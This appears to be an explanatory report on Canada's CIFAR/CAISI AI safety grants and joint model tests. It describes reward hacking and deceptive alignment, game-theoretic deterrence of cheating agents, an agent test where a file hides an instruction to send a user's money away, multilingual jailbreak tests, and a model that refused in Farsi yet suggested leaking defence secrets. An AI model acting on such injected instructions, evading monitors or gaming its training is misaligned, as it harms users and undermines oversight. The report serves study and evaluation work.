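When developers find a failure, they usually train the model not to repeat it. Kong, also at Amii and the University of Alberta, is studying whether developers can trust this correction. He is concerned with models that start to misbehave after release, for example by taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task (reward hacking) or by hiding that they have departed from their intended goal (deceptive alignment).

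In his project, Kong examines online fine-tuning, which Amii (2026) describes as correcting these behaviours through real-time training. He wants to know how to do this with few examples, and whether it can work as a safety mechanism or developers need more fundamental safeguards.

When a model behaves well after corrective training, the training may have removed the bad tendency, or the model may have learned to behave well only in situations like those in the training examples. For example, a model trained not to lie to customers might still lie about its own code. To tell which has happened, researchers have to test the model in situations the training didn't cover.

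Under the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that a correction has reduced a failure rate from 1% to below 0.01%, even if the correction took only a few hundred examples. Online fine-tuning also keeps changing the model, so tests of an earlier version don't fully apply to the current one. A method that makes correction easy could therefore still require extensive testing.

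A negative answer from Kong would also be useful, as a reason to spend less on repeated corrections and more on outside controls, such as limits on what an agent can access or monitors like McIlraith's.

Park's project at Amii and the University of British Columbia concerns diffusion models, which generate images and other content by gradually turning random noise into a finished result. These models can produce sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, and they can memorize private information from their training data. Park plans to develop techniques for removing problematic data points without using too much compute or making the model less useful.

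Kahn, a University of Toronto professor, is studying what models learn. Researchers cannot easily tell whether a model trained on internet text has found the real patterns behind the data, because nobody knows exactly what those patterns are. Kahn plans to use simulated data from high-energy physics instead. Researchers set the underlying quantities in these simulations, so they can check whether the model has recovered them. He also wants to study scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and compute. This is the least applied of the twelve projects, and physics data may be too different from language for the results to apply to language models.

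### Groups of AI agents

Testing one model at a time can miss problems that arise when several agents work together. Jin, at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, plans to look for guarantees against misbehaviour in such groups using game theory, the mathematics of how decision-makers respond to one another.

A simple example, not from Jin's project, shows what a guarantee of this kind could look like. Suppose an agent gains 1 point when it cheats without being caught and loses 9 points when a second agent catches it. If the second agent catches a share *q* of all cheating, the average gain from cheating is:

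(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q

Cheating stops benefiting the first agent once the second agent catches more than 10% of it. This holds however clever the first agent is, as long as the points reflect what it wants and it can't lower the chance of getting caught. But if the two agents cooperate and the second reports only half of the cheating it detects, it would have to detect 20% to have the same effect.

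In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the Alignment Project hopes that this style of reasoning will produce safeguards that still work as models become more capable. Whether it does depends on its assumptions about agents' goals. Researchers can prove what an agent with certain goals will do, but they often don't know what goals a trained model has, or whether it has stable goals at all. A proof about Jin's multi-agent systems would need tests to show that real agents behave as the proof assumes.

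Hadfield, who is affiliated with the Vector Institute and Johns Hopkins University, starts from the fact that people disagree about values. Many alignment methods train a model to match a set of preferences but don't determine whose preferences to use. Human societies handle this disagreement through institutions such as courts, which let people with different interests settle what is acceptable. Her Catalyst project will use debate to assess and improve how well AI agents reason about norms of acceptable behaviour as several agents learn together.

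In AI safety research, debate usually means that two models argue for different answers and a judge decides which made the better case. The idea is that flaws in an argument are easier to spot when an opponent points them out. This works best for questions with a right answer. When the question is whether an action is acceptable, the judge might reward the more persuasive agent instead of the one with better reasons, and there may be no correct answer to check the decision against. Hadfield would probably need to show that the agents' conclusions match those of real communities or institutions, including on cases new to the agents.

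### Safety in laboratories, vehicles and software

Three Catalyst projects deal with AI in particular kinds of work.

Aspuru-Guzik, at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, is designing safeguards for chemistry laboratories in which AI plans and runs the experiments. The safeguards, which borrow from aviation, include a physical recorder like an aircraft's black box, several AI agents that would oversee safety, and a digital copy of the laboratory that would track conditions there. The recorder would mainly help people investigate accidents, while the agents and the digital copy could help prevent them.

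Khomh of Polytechnique Montréal, with Ma and Goebel of the University of Alberta, is developing ways to test systems built on multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Their work focuses on robotics, autonomous driving and software coding. A model that does well on separate text and image tests can still fail when it must combine them, for example when a driving system misreads a road sign in unusual light. The team plans to produce benchmarks and testing methods that cover the whole system.

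Cheung and Guo, at McGill University, are studying how software engineers can stay in control when AI writes much of their code. They plan to interview or survey engineers, design interfaces with them and test the results. Theirs is the only one of the twelve projects that mainly studies people who use AI. It also addresses a weakness in many of the other safeguards, which depend on a person noticing and acting on a warning.

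### The Vector Institute's study of 11 models

CIFAR also counts a large comparison of AI models among its safety programme's achievements, and Davidson listed it as a highlight of 2025. The Vector Institute published the study on 10 April 2025, almost two months before CIFAR announced the first Catalyst grants, and its account of the work doesn't mention CAISI funding. The study therefore didn't result from the twelve grants, though CIFAR's support for the national AI institutes may explain why it appears on the list.

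For Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025), the institute's engineers ran 11 models through 16 benchmarks. Five of the models had openly available weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves:

- Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B
- Meta's Llama 3.1 70B
- Cohere's Command R+
- Mistral Large
- DeepSeek-R1

The six closed models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

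Some benchmarks consisted of single questions about subjects such as biology, mathematics or the content of an image. Others required the model to complete a task with several steps, such as fixing a bug in a program or using a web browser. Two of these were specifically about safety. AgentHarm measures how a model responds to harmful requests, and the Capture the Flag exercises test whether it can break into computer systems.

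The closed models generally did better, especially on complex tasks, but DeepSeek-R1 was competitive on most benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the strongest at tasks with several steps. They also refused more harmful requests than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All 11 models struggled with open-ended planning and did poorly on software engineering unless they had tools designed for it. Most did much worse on questions about images when they had to write their own answer instead of choosing from a list.

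These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced all 11 models and newer ones are far better at software engineering. The results also measure ability more than safety. A model that scores well on a mathematics benchmark may still be unsafe to use in a hospital, and one with a high refusal rate on AgentHarm may still comply with a determined attacker.

The study's methods have lasted better. The engineers published their code, and Vector Institute's *Evaluation Leaderboard* shows how each model handled individual test questions, so outsiders can check the scores. The study used Inspect Evals, a collection of open-source safety tests that Vector had helped develop with the UK's AI Security Institute. Canadian engineers therefore already had experience with shared British testing tools, which CAISI could use to test newer models.

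## Funded research on misinformation, courts, language and institutions

CIFAR's other twelve awards mostly concern people who use AI or deal with its results, such as voters, judges, patients and speakers of languages that models handle badly. These awards are two of the June 2025 Catalyst Projects, the two Solution Networks, and the eight sociotechnical Catalyst Projects of March 2026. CIPHER, which tracks Russian disinformation, is the only one known to have produced a tool that people outside its research team use.

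### Tracking foreign disinformation with CIPHER

Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at Amii and the University of Alberta, leads CIPHER with Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina, who studies social media in armed conflict. The system divides the work between software and people:

1. The software scans foreign media sites for dubious claims and shows which themes are growing or fading, with data as recent as the last 24 hours.
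2. A human fact-checker assesses the claims it flags.
3. An analyst writes a report that gives readers the facts and the history behind the story.

In one example from Calgary Journal's *Canadian researchers develop AI tool to fight online disinformation* (2026), CIPHER flagged a Russian outlet's report that Alberta was moving towards independence. Separatists in the province had held events and reportedly spoken with US officials, but no process of separation was under way. Because the story was partly true, the checker needed some knowledge of Canadian politics to see what was wrong with it.

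The main evidence that CIPHER works comes from Marcus Kolga, who runs the monitoring group DisinfoWatch. In The Kyiv Independent's *Canadian AI software could flip Russia's disinformation war on Europe*, he called the tool "scarily accurate" and said it had cut an analysis that used to take him half a day to a day down to a few hours. Kolga has 20 years of experience, but he isn't an independent tester, because he worked with McQuinn on the 2023 report that led to the project.

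According to the University of Maryland's *New grant with Cody Buntain*, the grant's main objective was to build and rigorously evaluate a proof of concept for detecting Russian operations in text and images. An evaluation would need to measure what share of flagged claims are disinformation and what share of circulating disinformation the software flags. People checking flagged claims can correct false alarms but don't see what the software missed, so someone would also have to read a sample of unflagged articles. The team does not appear to have published either figure.

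CAISI is only partly responsible for CIPHER. The project began about two years before the June 2025 grant, which paid for one stage of its development.

McQuinn's team has been training CIPHER on Russian-language material and expects to add Chinese. He also hopes to predict which stories Russian outlets will promote around a coming event, so that analysts can warn audiences beforehand. He has suggested that CIPHER could also examine information from the United States. That would be harder, because the Russian state openly controls outlets such as RT, while much of what Americans publish about Canada is ordinary political speech. Analysts would need a way to distinguish foreign disinformation campaigns from mistaken claims by individuals abroad.

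### Keeping false claims out of AI answers

The second misinformation project from 2025 concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as "Ottawa – capital of – Canada". Search tools and chatbots use them to look up answers. Brooks reported that Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, Jian Tang of Mila and Benjamin Fung of McGill University plan to detect malicious changes to these graphs and limit the damage.

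One false or missing link can affect many answers, because software combines links to infer new facts. If someone deletes the link between a medicine and one of its ingredients, the system may miss every warning that depends on that ingredient. The team plans to use adversarial training, in which researchers deliberately corrupt a graph and train a model to cope with the changes. This is hard because true new information also looks unusual, so a defence that rejected every surprising entry would block false ones but leave the graph out of date.

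Jean-François Godbout of Mila and the Université de Montréal leads a 2026 project on using AI to correct factual misconceptions. His team will run experiments with English- and French-speaking Canadians to see how well this works, then use the findings in teaching materials and open-source fact-checking tools such as Veracity. The researchers will also examine whether it is ethical to adapt an AI's replies to a person's way of thinking, a technique that could also make false arguments more convincing.

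### Disputed recordings in court

Bagheri also co-directs the Solution Network on courts with Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor at the University of Waterloo. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes the network's plan for a free, open-source tool to identify fake images and videos, as well as court documents that contain material made up by a language model.

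*An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* (Wilbur, 2026) describes Grossman's two categories of AI evidence. In the first, both sides acknowledge that someone used AI, for example to enhance a video, but argue about whether the software is reliable. Courts already have rules for this, and can ask about testing, error rates and bias. In the second, one side says a recording is genuine and the other says the event never happened, so the court first has to decide whether the recording is real.

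Grossman has heard of custody disputes in which one parent offers a recording of the other screaming at the children. Anyone with a computer and some online samples of a voice can now clone it, and most people can't hear or see the difference. Hiring an expert for every family or small-claims case would cost too much. A tool for such a case would have to:

- look for signs of fabrication in the recording and in its metadata, such as the time stamp and device information;
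- give a confidence score, including a clear warning when the result is uncertain;
- show the reasons for the score, so that both parents can challenge them;
- be usable by a parent without a lawyer;
- leave the decision to the judge.

The tool's confidence score will be easy to misread. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recordings submitted to courts, 50 are fake, and the tool flags 90% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine recordings. It would then flag 45 fake recordings and 95 genuine ones, so a flagged recording would more likely be genuine than fake.

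| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 45 | 5 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 |

About two-thirds of the flagged recordings would be genuine, even though the tool is right 90% of the time. A judge who took a flag as proof would throw out a lot of genuine evidence. The five fakes that passed might also seem more credible than if nobody had checked them. Nobody knows what share of real court evidence is fake, so the team can't directly convert a score into the probability that a particular recording is fabricated.

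The researchers have started by pairing real documents and images with closely matched fakes, which helps a model learn the traces of forgery instead of differences in subject. The team will add audio later, so the custody recording is among the last things the tool will handle. They also plan contests in which outsiders try to get forged material past the tool.

Publishing the code lets lawyers and other researchers inspect it, but it also lets forgers keep adjusting a fake until it passes. Grossman accepts that the tool may not stop the most sophisticated criminals. She doesn't expect watermarks to solve the problem either, because people can remove them from fakes or add them to genuine files. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* argues that existing general-purpose tools are too imprecise for courts and don't fit legal procedures.

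### Bias against Nigerian Pidgin

The other Solution Network deals with Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language with more than 140 million speakers, mainly in West Africa. Models trained on standard English often misclassify it as toxic or offensive. A social media filter may delete harmless posts, or an automated service may give Pidgin speakers worse service. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University lead the network, which also has three members at Nigerian universities. Canada's International Development Research Centre co-funds the network.

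The team plans to create the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin, along with open-source tools for finding and reducing bias. One basic test would give a filter pairs of harmless messages with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in Pidgin. If the filter flagged 2% of the English messages and 10% of the Pidgin ones, it would be five times as likely to flag a harmless message written in Pidgin.

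Making the filter more lenient towards Pidgin would reduce these mistakes but could also let through more real abuse. The benchmark therefore also needs harmful messages, judged by people who know the language. A citizen network in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and models. Ogbuokiri hopes the project will also help immigrant and Indigenous communities in Canada who speak other varieties of English. They could reuse the method, but each variety would need its own test messages and judges.

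### Experiments on persuasion and trust

Three of the March 2026 projects test how AI changes what people think or decide. Davidson described their designs without giving sample sizes, and none of the teams appears to have published results from its grant.

| Project | What the team will test | Participants | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated political conversations: Semra Sevi and Can Mekik, University of Toronto | Several conversations with the same chatbot against a single one, and the effect of personalization | A nationally representative sample of voters, surveyed several times | Political attitudes, trust and openness to changing one's mind |
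| Artificial empathy in health care: Michael Inzlicht, University of Toronto | Which features of an empathetic reply create unjustified trust | Large-scale experiments | Trust and the quality of decisions |
| AI advice in public consultations: Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson, University of Waterloo | A second AI system that detects and counters biased information | Survey respondents and small citizens' panels | The persuasive effect of AI and how well the safeguard limits it |

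#### Repeated conversations with a chatbot

A single conversation with an AI bot can change political views. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes a US experiment in which people chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported one of the 2024 presidential candidates. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved more than two points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

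Most of this research measures people's attitudes right after a conversation with a model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, participants rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and immediately after talking to a model. A single session can't show whether people who use the same chatbot every day would become more trusting of it or learn to resist it.

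Sevi and Mekik also want to separate the effects of familiarity and personalization. A simple version of their experiment would have three groups. One would have a single conversation with a chatbot, another would have several with a chatbot that kept no record of them, and the last would have several with a chatbot that adapted its arguments to what the person had said before. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of repetition, and comparing the last two would show the effect of personalization.

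Earlier research reviewed in *Tailored to you* (2026) suggests that personalization may add little. Tailoring arguments to a person's demographics or initial views had a small effect compared with using a larger model, different training or another rhetorical strategy. But those arguments drew on a few facts about the person, not on weeks of conversation.

People may also drop out between surveys, and if those who dislike the chatbot are more likely to leave, it will look more persuasive than it is. In a conference abstract, Sevi and Mekik described a preregistered experiment with 1,293 adults who took part in both waves. The experiment is closely related to the funded project, but it isn't clear whether CIFAR's grant paid for it.

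#### Artificial empathy in health care

An empathetic reply from an AI system can make a medical conversation go better, but it may also lead people to trust bad advice. Inzlicht plans to study this with signal detection theory, a way to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The usual measure of the first is

d′ = z(share of sound advice accepted) − z(share of unsound advice accepted)

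where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways a warm tone could cause harm.

| Tone of the advice | Sound advice accepted | Unsound advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Warm, people become less cautious | 96% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Warm, people judge less well | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

People accept half of the unsound advice in both warm cases, but the remedies differ. In the second row, they can still tell good advice from bad but accept more of both, so a warning might restore their caution. In the third row, they have become worse at telling the two apart, and a general warning would make them reject sound advice as well. Inzlicht's team plans to help design "circuit breakers", safeguards for when empathy makes decisions worse.

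Davidson's summary calls the risk "deceptive alignment", a term also used in Kong's project. The two projects study different problems, though, because a chatbot can create false trust with a caring tone without hiding any goal.

#### AI advice in public consultations

Governments sometimes ask a mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen to reflect the population, to study an issue and recommend a policy. If its members get their information from AI, a biased model could influence the recommendation. Wynes and Johnson argue that human peer review is often too slow to prevent this. They will test a "red-team" AI system that checks the information for bias as people use it.

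Showing that the safeguard makes people change their minds less won't be enough, because good information should change some minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a standard based on deliberative polling, which measures people's opinions after they have learned about and discussed an issue. The paper applies this standard to an experiment in which 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals. Wynes and Johnson could use a similar standard to tell harmful influence from useful influence. They would also need to check the red-team system itself, especially if it came from the same developer as the first model and shared its biases.

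### Voting on how a model should behave

Developers often train a model by asking people which of two answers they prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager of the University of Waterloo and Rohit Lamba of Cornell University want to include the strength of those preferences, using methods such as quadratic voting.

In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits to spend across several questions. One vote on a question takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9 and four take 16. Each extra vote takes more credits than the last, so people cast many votes only on questions that matter a lot to them.

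Suppose five people have 25 credits each, and one question is whether a chatbot should refuse to joke about a local tragedy. Three people mildly oppose the rule, and two who lost relatives strongly support it.

| Group | Credits each person spends | Votes each person gets | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mild opponents | 1 | 1 | 3 against |
| Two strong supporters | 16 | 4 | 8 for |

An ordinary vote would reject the rule by three to two, but here it passes by eight to three. In exchange, each supporter has only 9 credits left for all the other questions.

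A community could steer a model this way by voting on a list of such questions. The developer could then use the totals to decide how much weight to give each preference in training. Tests would have to show that the trained model follows the result. Davidson described the goal as protocols that let communities steer a model while protecting it from harmful exploitation, but gave no detailed procedure.

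Cheating is a serious problem for any such system. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that people who understand how a developer combines their feedback may misreport their preferences to influence the model. Quadratic voting is especially vulnerable to fake accounts. One person with 16 credits can buy four votes, but someone who splits them among 16 accounts can buy 16 votes. A community would therefore have to verify who is voting, and even then, groups that coordinated could gain an advantage.

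*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the economists' term "strategyproof" for a procedure in which nobody can get a better result by lying. Averaging is not strategyproof. If three people rate how cautious a model should be, and their true answers are 4, 4 and 7, the average is 5. The third person can raise it to 6 by answering 10. Using the middle answer removes this incentive, because the result stays at 4 whether the third person answers 7 or 10. But the middle answer ignores how much people care, which Possnig's team wants to capture. The team will have to find an acceptable compromise between capturing this and removing the incentive to lie.

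### Certifying AI for professional roles

Jesse Perla, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Serena Wang, all at the University of British Columbia, are studying how to certify AI for particular jobs in fields such as health care and finance. They argue that current rules focus on technical malfunctions and don't establish whether a system is fit for a professional role.

Part of their framework would test economic rationality, which roughly means making consistent choices. A financial agent that prefers investment A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and shouldn't change its advice because someone describes the same risk in different words. The team will also use behavioural game theory, which models how people and other decision-makers actually behave, to study how several agents interact.

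Consistency is necessary for many jobs but isn't enough. An agent that always steered clients towards the investments with the highest fees could pass every consistency test. Professional exams for people rely on the assumption that someone who answers hard questions can handle easy ones, which is often false for AI models. A certificate would need to cover a wide range of routine work and identify the model version it applied to. The results could be useful to the government, which promised in AI for All to create a certification scheme for AI products.

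Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto address a related weakness in models, which often rely on surface patterns and miss the social setting. If patients from one neighbourhood skip more appointments, a model might infer that they care less about their health when the real cause is poor public transport. The team wants to add causal reasoning and knowledge of institutions to AI agents so that they make fewer such mistakes.

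### Indigenous governance of AI

Victoria Lemieux of the University of British Columbia is working with Jacob Taylor of First Nations University, Robin Billy of the Secwepemc Nation and Ethan Clark of Nationsfirst Technologies on a way for Indigenous communities to oversee AI themselves. They start from the view that AI safety frameworks often overlook Indigenous rights and data sovereignty, a people's right to control data about themselves.

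The project treats AI safety as a common-pool resource, a concept the political economist Elinor Ostrom applied to fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, which many people share and any user can damage. She found that communities can often manage such resources by making their own rules, watching for violations and punishing them in proportion to their seriousness. The team combines her theory with the Great Law of Peace, the constitution of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, and with the principle of considering the next seven generations.

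The researchers plan to test the model in a "living lab", using decentralized infrastructure and technology that protects privacy. A community could use such a system to decide who may access its records and for what purpose, and to withdraw permission. The community would have much less power over companies that have already trained models on public material about it. The Secwepemc, in British Columbia, have their own legal traditions, so the team can't assume that a model drawing on Haudenosaunee law will suit every nation.

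### Mila's AI Safety Studio

CIFAR counts Mila's AI Safety Studio among the programme's achievements, although it isn't one of the 24 awards. Mila (2025) attributed the funding for the Studio's first project to the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", almost certainly a mistranslation of CAISI's French name. The Studio builds external safeguards, develops tests for long conversations and studies how to align models with human values.

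The Studio's first subject is the danger chatbots pose to people in psychological distress, including those who use them as companions. Its head, Simona Gandrabur, proposed this focus when she joined, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*. "AI psychosis" is an informal name for cases in which a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions over a long period. Families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

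Developers try to train models to respond safely, but these protections can weaken over a long conversation. The Studio therefore works on filters that run outside the model. University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* explains that these filters can check a user's message before the chatbot receives it and the reply before the user sees it. They can then block a dangerous exchange, reword the reply or direct the person to help.

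The first filter came out in July 2026, in partnership with ROOST, a non-profit that makes open-source safety tools. It is a small model that runs on an ordinary computer and checks chatbot replies for encouragement of suicide or assistance with it. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* gives the early results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,200 artificial examples that the team kept out of training | F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 |
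| A smaller set of handwritten examples with indirect or coded language | Recall of about 0.89 |

Recall is the share of dangerous replies that the filter catches, and the F1 score combines recall with the share of flagged replies that are actually dangerous. The second result, in which the filter missed about one in nine indirect cases, is probably closer to what developers should expect. People wrote those cases for the test, so the developers still have to find out how well the filter works on real conversations.

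The filter also checks one reply at a time, so it may miss a chatbot that strengthens a delusion over several months if no single reply looks dangerous. Gandrabur told BetaKit that the biggest difficulty was getting real data on how conversations drift towards psychosis. Mila (2026) described the release as an early version and planned later tools to assess longer conversations and users' messages. Mila intended to review the project after one year by counting correctly detected cases of distress and measuring the rate of false alarms.

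### Present harms and loss of control

The Studio's focus fits Régis and Papernot's decision to put known and emerging harms ahead of existential risk. According to Lowey, their reasoning was largely about trust, because people won't adopt AI they consider unsafe and a safety failure nobody had prepared for would set adoption back. They also wanted research that would help policy-makers and the Canadian AI industry.

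The small budget further supports their choice. CIFAR has $27 million, while AI companies spend hundreds of millions to billions of dollars on new models. These companies have their own reasons to keep their models under control, and the best access to them, but few would pay for a benchmark in Nigerian Pidgin or a tool for Canadian family courts. Remedies for deepfakes are also easier to test than remedies for much more capable future systems, because researchers can already try them on real examples.

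The case for starting with loss of control is that the harm could be severe and research takes years to produce usable methods. *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025) covered the international report that Bengio led, which warned that AI agents could take harmful actions on their own or fall under an attacker's control, and that developers lacked good ways to monitor and measure such risks. If a programme waits until a danger is well established, its results may come too late, and people might not be able to reverse a serious loss of control the way a court can reverse a wrong judgment.

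According to the same report, experts disagree about how large these risks are. This makes it hard to be confident either that loss of control should come first or that it can be left for later.

CIFAR has since described the programme's scope more broadly. Its October 2025 call emphasized the most advanced models and listed alignment among CAISI's priorities. In January 2026, Davidson included the loss of human control among the risks the programme aims to address. The awards are a better guide to the programme's balance than these descriptions. The table sorts all 24 awards by main purpose and counts the March 2026 grants at their maximum value.

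| Main purpose | Awards | Committed | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing harms from current uses of AI, such as deception, bias and loss of privacy | 9 | $2.26 million | 54% |
| Keeping AI systems under human direction | 7 | $0.96 million | 23% |
| Reliability, social norms and governance, which can serve both aims | 8 | $0.96 million | 23% |

The middle row consists of the projects led by McIlraith, Bengio, Hadfield, Jiang, Kong, Jin and Kahn. The first row includes Park's work on image models, both misinformation projects from 2025, both Solution Networks, Godbout's project and the three experiments on persuasion and trust. Some of these classifications are debatable, but even if all eight awards in the last row counted as research on human control, that category would receive only 46% of the money.

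The two Solution Networks account for much of the gap because together they receive $1.4 million. The portfolio also looks more balanced than CIFAR's own competitions were, because four of the seven awards for research on human control came through the British-led Alignment Project. In its own competitions, CIFAR awarded such research three grants worth $300,000, or about 9% of the money.

The next awards will probably widen the difference. According to Memorial University, the 2026 call for Solution Networks requires proposals to address the risks of advanced AI "at scale", but it covers only two topics, synthetic content and the Global South. A team working on the Global South could still propose work on loss of control. If none does, and CIFAR funds three networks at $700,000 each, the share of funding for keeping AI under human direction will fall from 23% to 15%.

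## Government research, model testing and foreign partners

The NRC had begun 13 government-directed projects for CAISI by 2025. At the launch, CIFAR said the projects would cover subjects such as cybersecurity and national security. CAISI has also tested AI models jointly with foreign institutes, and in 2026 Canada signed several agreements to do more of this.

### The NRC's projects

CAISI has been most prominent abroad for its work on synthetic content. According to ISED, it co-led the discussions of AI-generated material at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In 2025, the Canadian and Australian industry departments issued the network's *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*. Such an agenda is a starting point for research on detecting fakes, but it doesn't show that any method works.

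The NRC is also setting up an AI Safety Lab with money from CAISI. It advertised for someone to establish the lab and hire its team in *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, a job posting that closed on 8 June 2026. The lab is to run large-scale safety tests on frontier models (the most advanced ones), create new benchmarks, and turn the results into tools and advice for policy-makers.

The NRC was still recruiting the lab's first leader 19 months after CAISI opened. It wanted candidates with experience using testing software such as the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. If the lab adopts the same software, it could repeat a partner's test and check whether it gets the same result.

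The posting required only reliability status, a background check that doesn't by itself give access to classified information. That is enough for most research on released models. But testing whether a model can attack a government network could produce classified results, so the lab would need some staff with a higher clearance for that work.

### Three joint tests

The international network has published three joint tests. Its members use them more to improve testing methods than for the scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each of the ten members did.

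| Exercise | Models | Subject | Recorded Canadian work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | None by name |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages; separate cybersecurity tests | Translation, human grading and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi |
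| AI agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models in the fraud and data-leak tests | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; separate cybersecurity tests | The same work for Farsi; analysis of records from the cybersecurity tests |

The US, UK and Singapore ran the pilot in the month CAISI opened. Other members gave "input" but aren't named in the pilot's report, so Canada's part in the pilot is unknown.

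#### Safeguards in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the procedure:

1. The institutes chose 699 prompts from public datasets. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.
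2. Native speakers translated the prompts or corrected machine translations. For some languages, including both of Canada's, they translated only part of the set.
3. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on both models.
4. A third model, the judge, graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable.
5. People who knew the language graded the same answers, and their decision counted when they disagreed with the judge.

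One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, but Vij and colleagues don't say which was which. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, and both models did worst at resisting jailbreaks.

The judge was not reliable enough for the institutes to use in automatic testing. It disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 8.9% in Farsi and 18.9% in Japanese. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice.

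#### The Canadian results for Cantonese and Farsi

The Canadian team translated 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi. Its results show that testers who don't know the language can miss a lot.

The models rarely answered in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English to half of the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to 42%. The other used Mandarin for 43% and a mixture of Mandarin and Cantonese for another 42%. A "Cantonese" score therefore mostly measures how safe the models are when they understand a Cantonese request but reply in another language.

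One test question also treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, although the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. A model that helped the user would have failed the test for assisting with something legal in Canada. The team recommended choosing prompts with each country's law and culture in mind.

The team compared 496 Farsi answers with their English counterparts. In 21 cases, about 4%, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one wasn't, but the judge accepted all 21 Farsi answers. When a user asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, a model's English answer was to avoid contact and call the authorities. The Farsi answer was similar but suggested talking to the neighbour. In another case, a model refused in Farsi to reveal defence secrets, then recommended passing that kind of information through popular messaging apps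 like Telegram.

The judge also missed refusals that didn't come at the start of an answer. Farsi speakers may consider a blunt "no" impolite, and the models often gave an explanation before refusing. A tester who relied on the judge's count would have underestimated how often the models refused in Farsi.

A single person graded the Farsi answers, and the team didn't count how often the Farsi answer was safer than the English one. The 21 cases therefore show that a safeguard can fail in translation, but not that the models were less safe in Farsi overall. Cantonese answers were less safe than the English ones about as often as they were safer. Neither Canadian set included jailbreaking, the category in which the models did worst, so the fairly good scores in both languages probably overstate the models' safety.

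#### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The July 2025 exercise moved from testing models' answers to testing agents' actions. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks for the Singapore-led tests, half on fraud and half on leaks. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they couldn't send real money or publish real passwords.

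| Situation | Example | How the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Find a fake passport | Refuses |
| The user's task is harmless, but a file contains a hidden malicious instruction | The file tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | Ignores or rejects the instruction without refusing the user's task |
| An ordinary task has an unsafe way to do it | Post a list of tweets, one of which contains a password | Leaves out the password or asks the user |

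An agent that refuses a harmless task fails that task, so a developer can't get a perfect score with a model that refuses everything. This makes the pass rate more useful but harder to interpret, because a low rate can mean that the agent is dangerous or that it is overcautious.

Grading the agents was harder than grading chatbot answers. Two judge models read the full record of each task. Adan and colleagues report that the judges disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge, and were usually least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One judge's developer said the model supported only English, which may explain part of the problem.

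Suppose people pass an agent on 60 of 100 tasks. A judge wrongly passes 12 of the other 40 and wrongly fails 3 of the 60. It disagrees with people on 15 tasks, but its pass rate of 69% is only 9 points too high because some of the mistakes cancel out. If all 15 mistakes had gone the same way, the score would have been off by 15 points. At a disagreement rate of 41%, the error could reach 41 points, enough to make an unsafe agent look safe.

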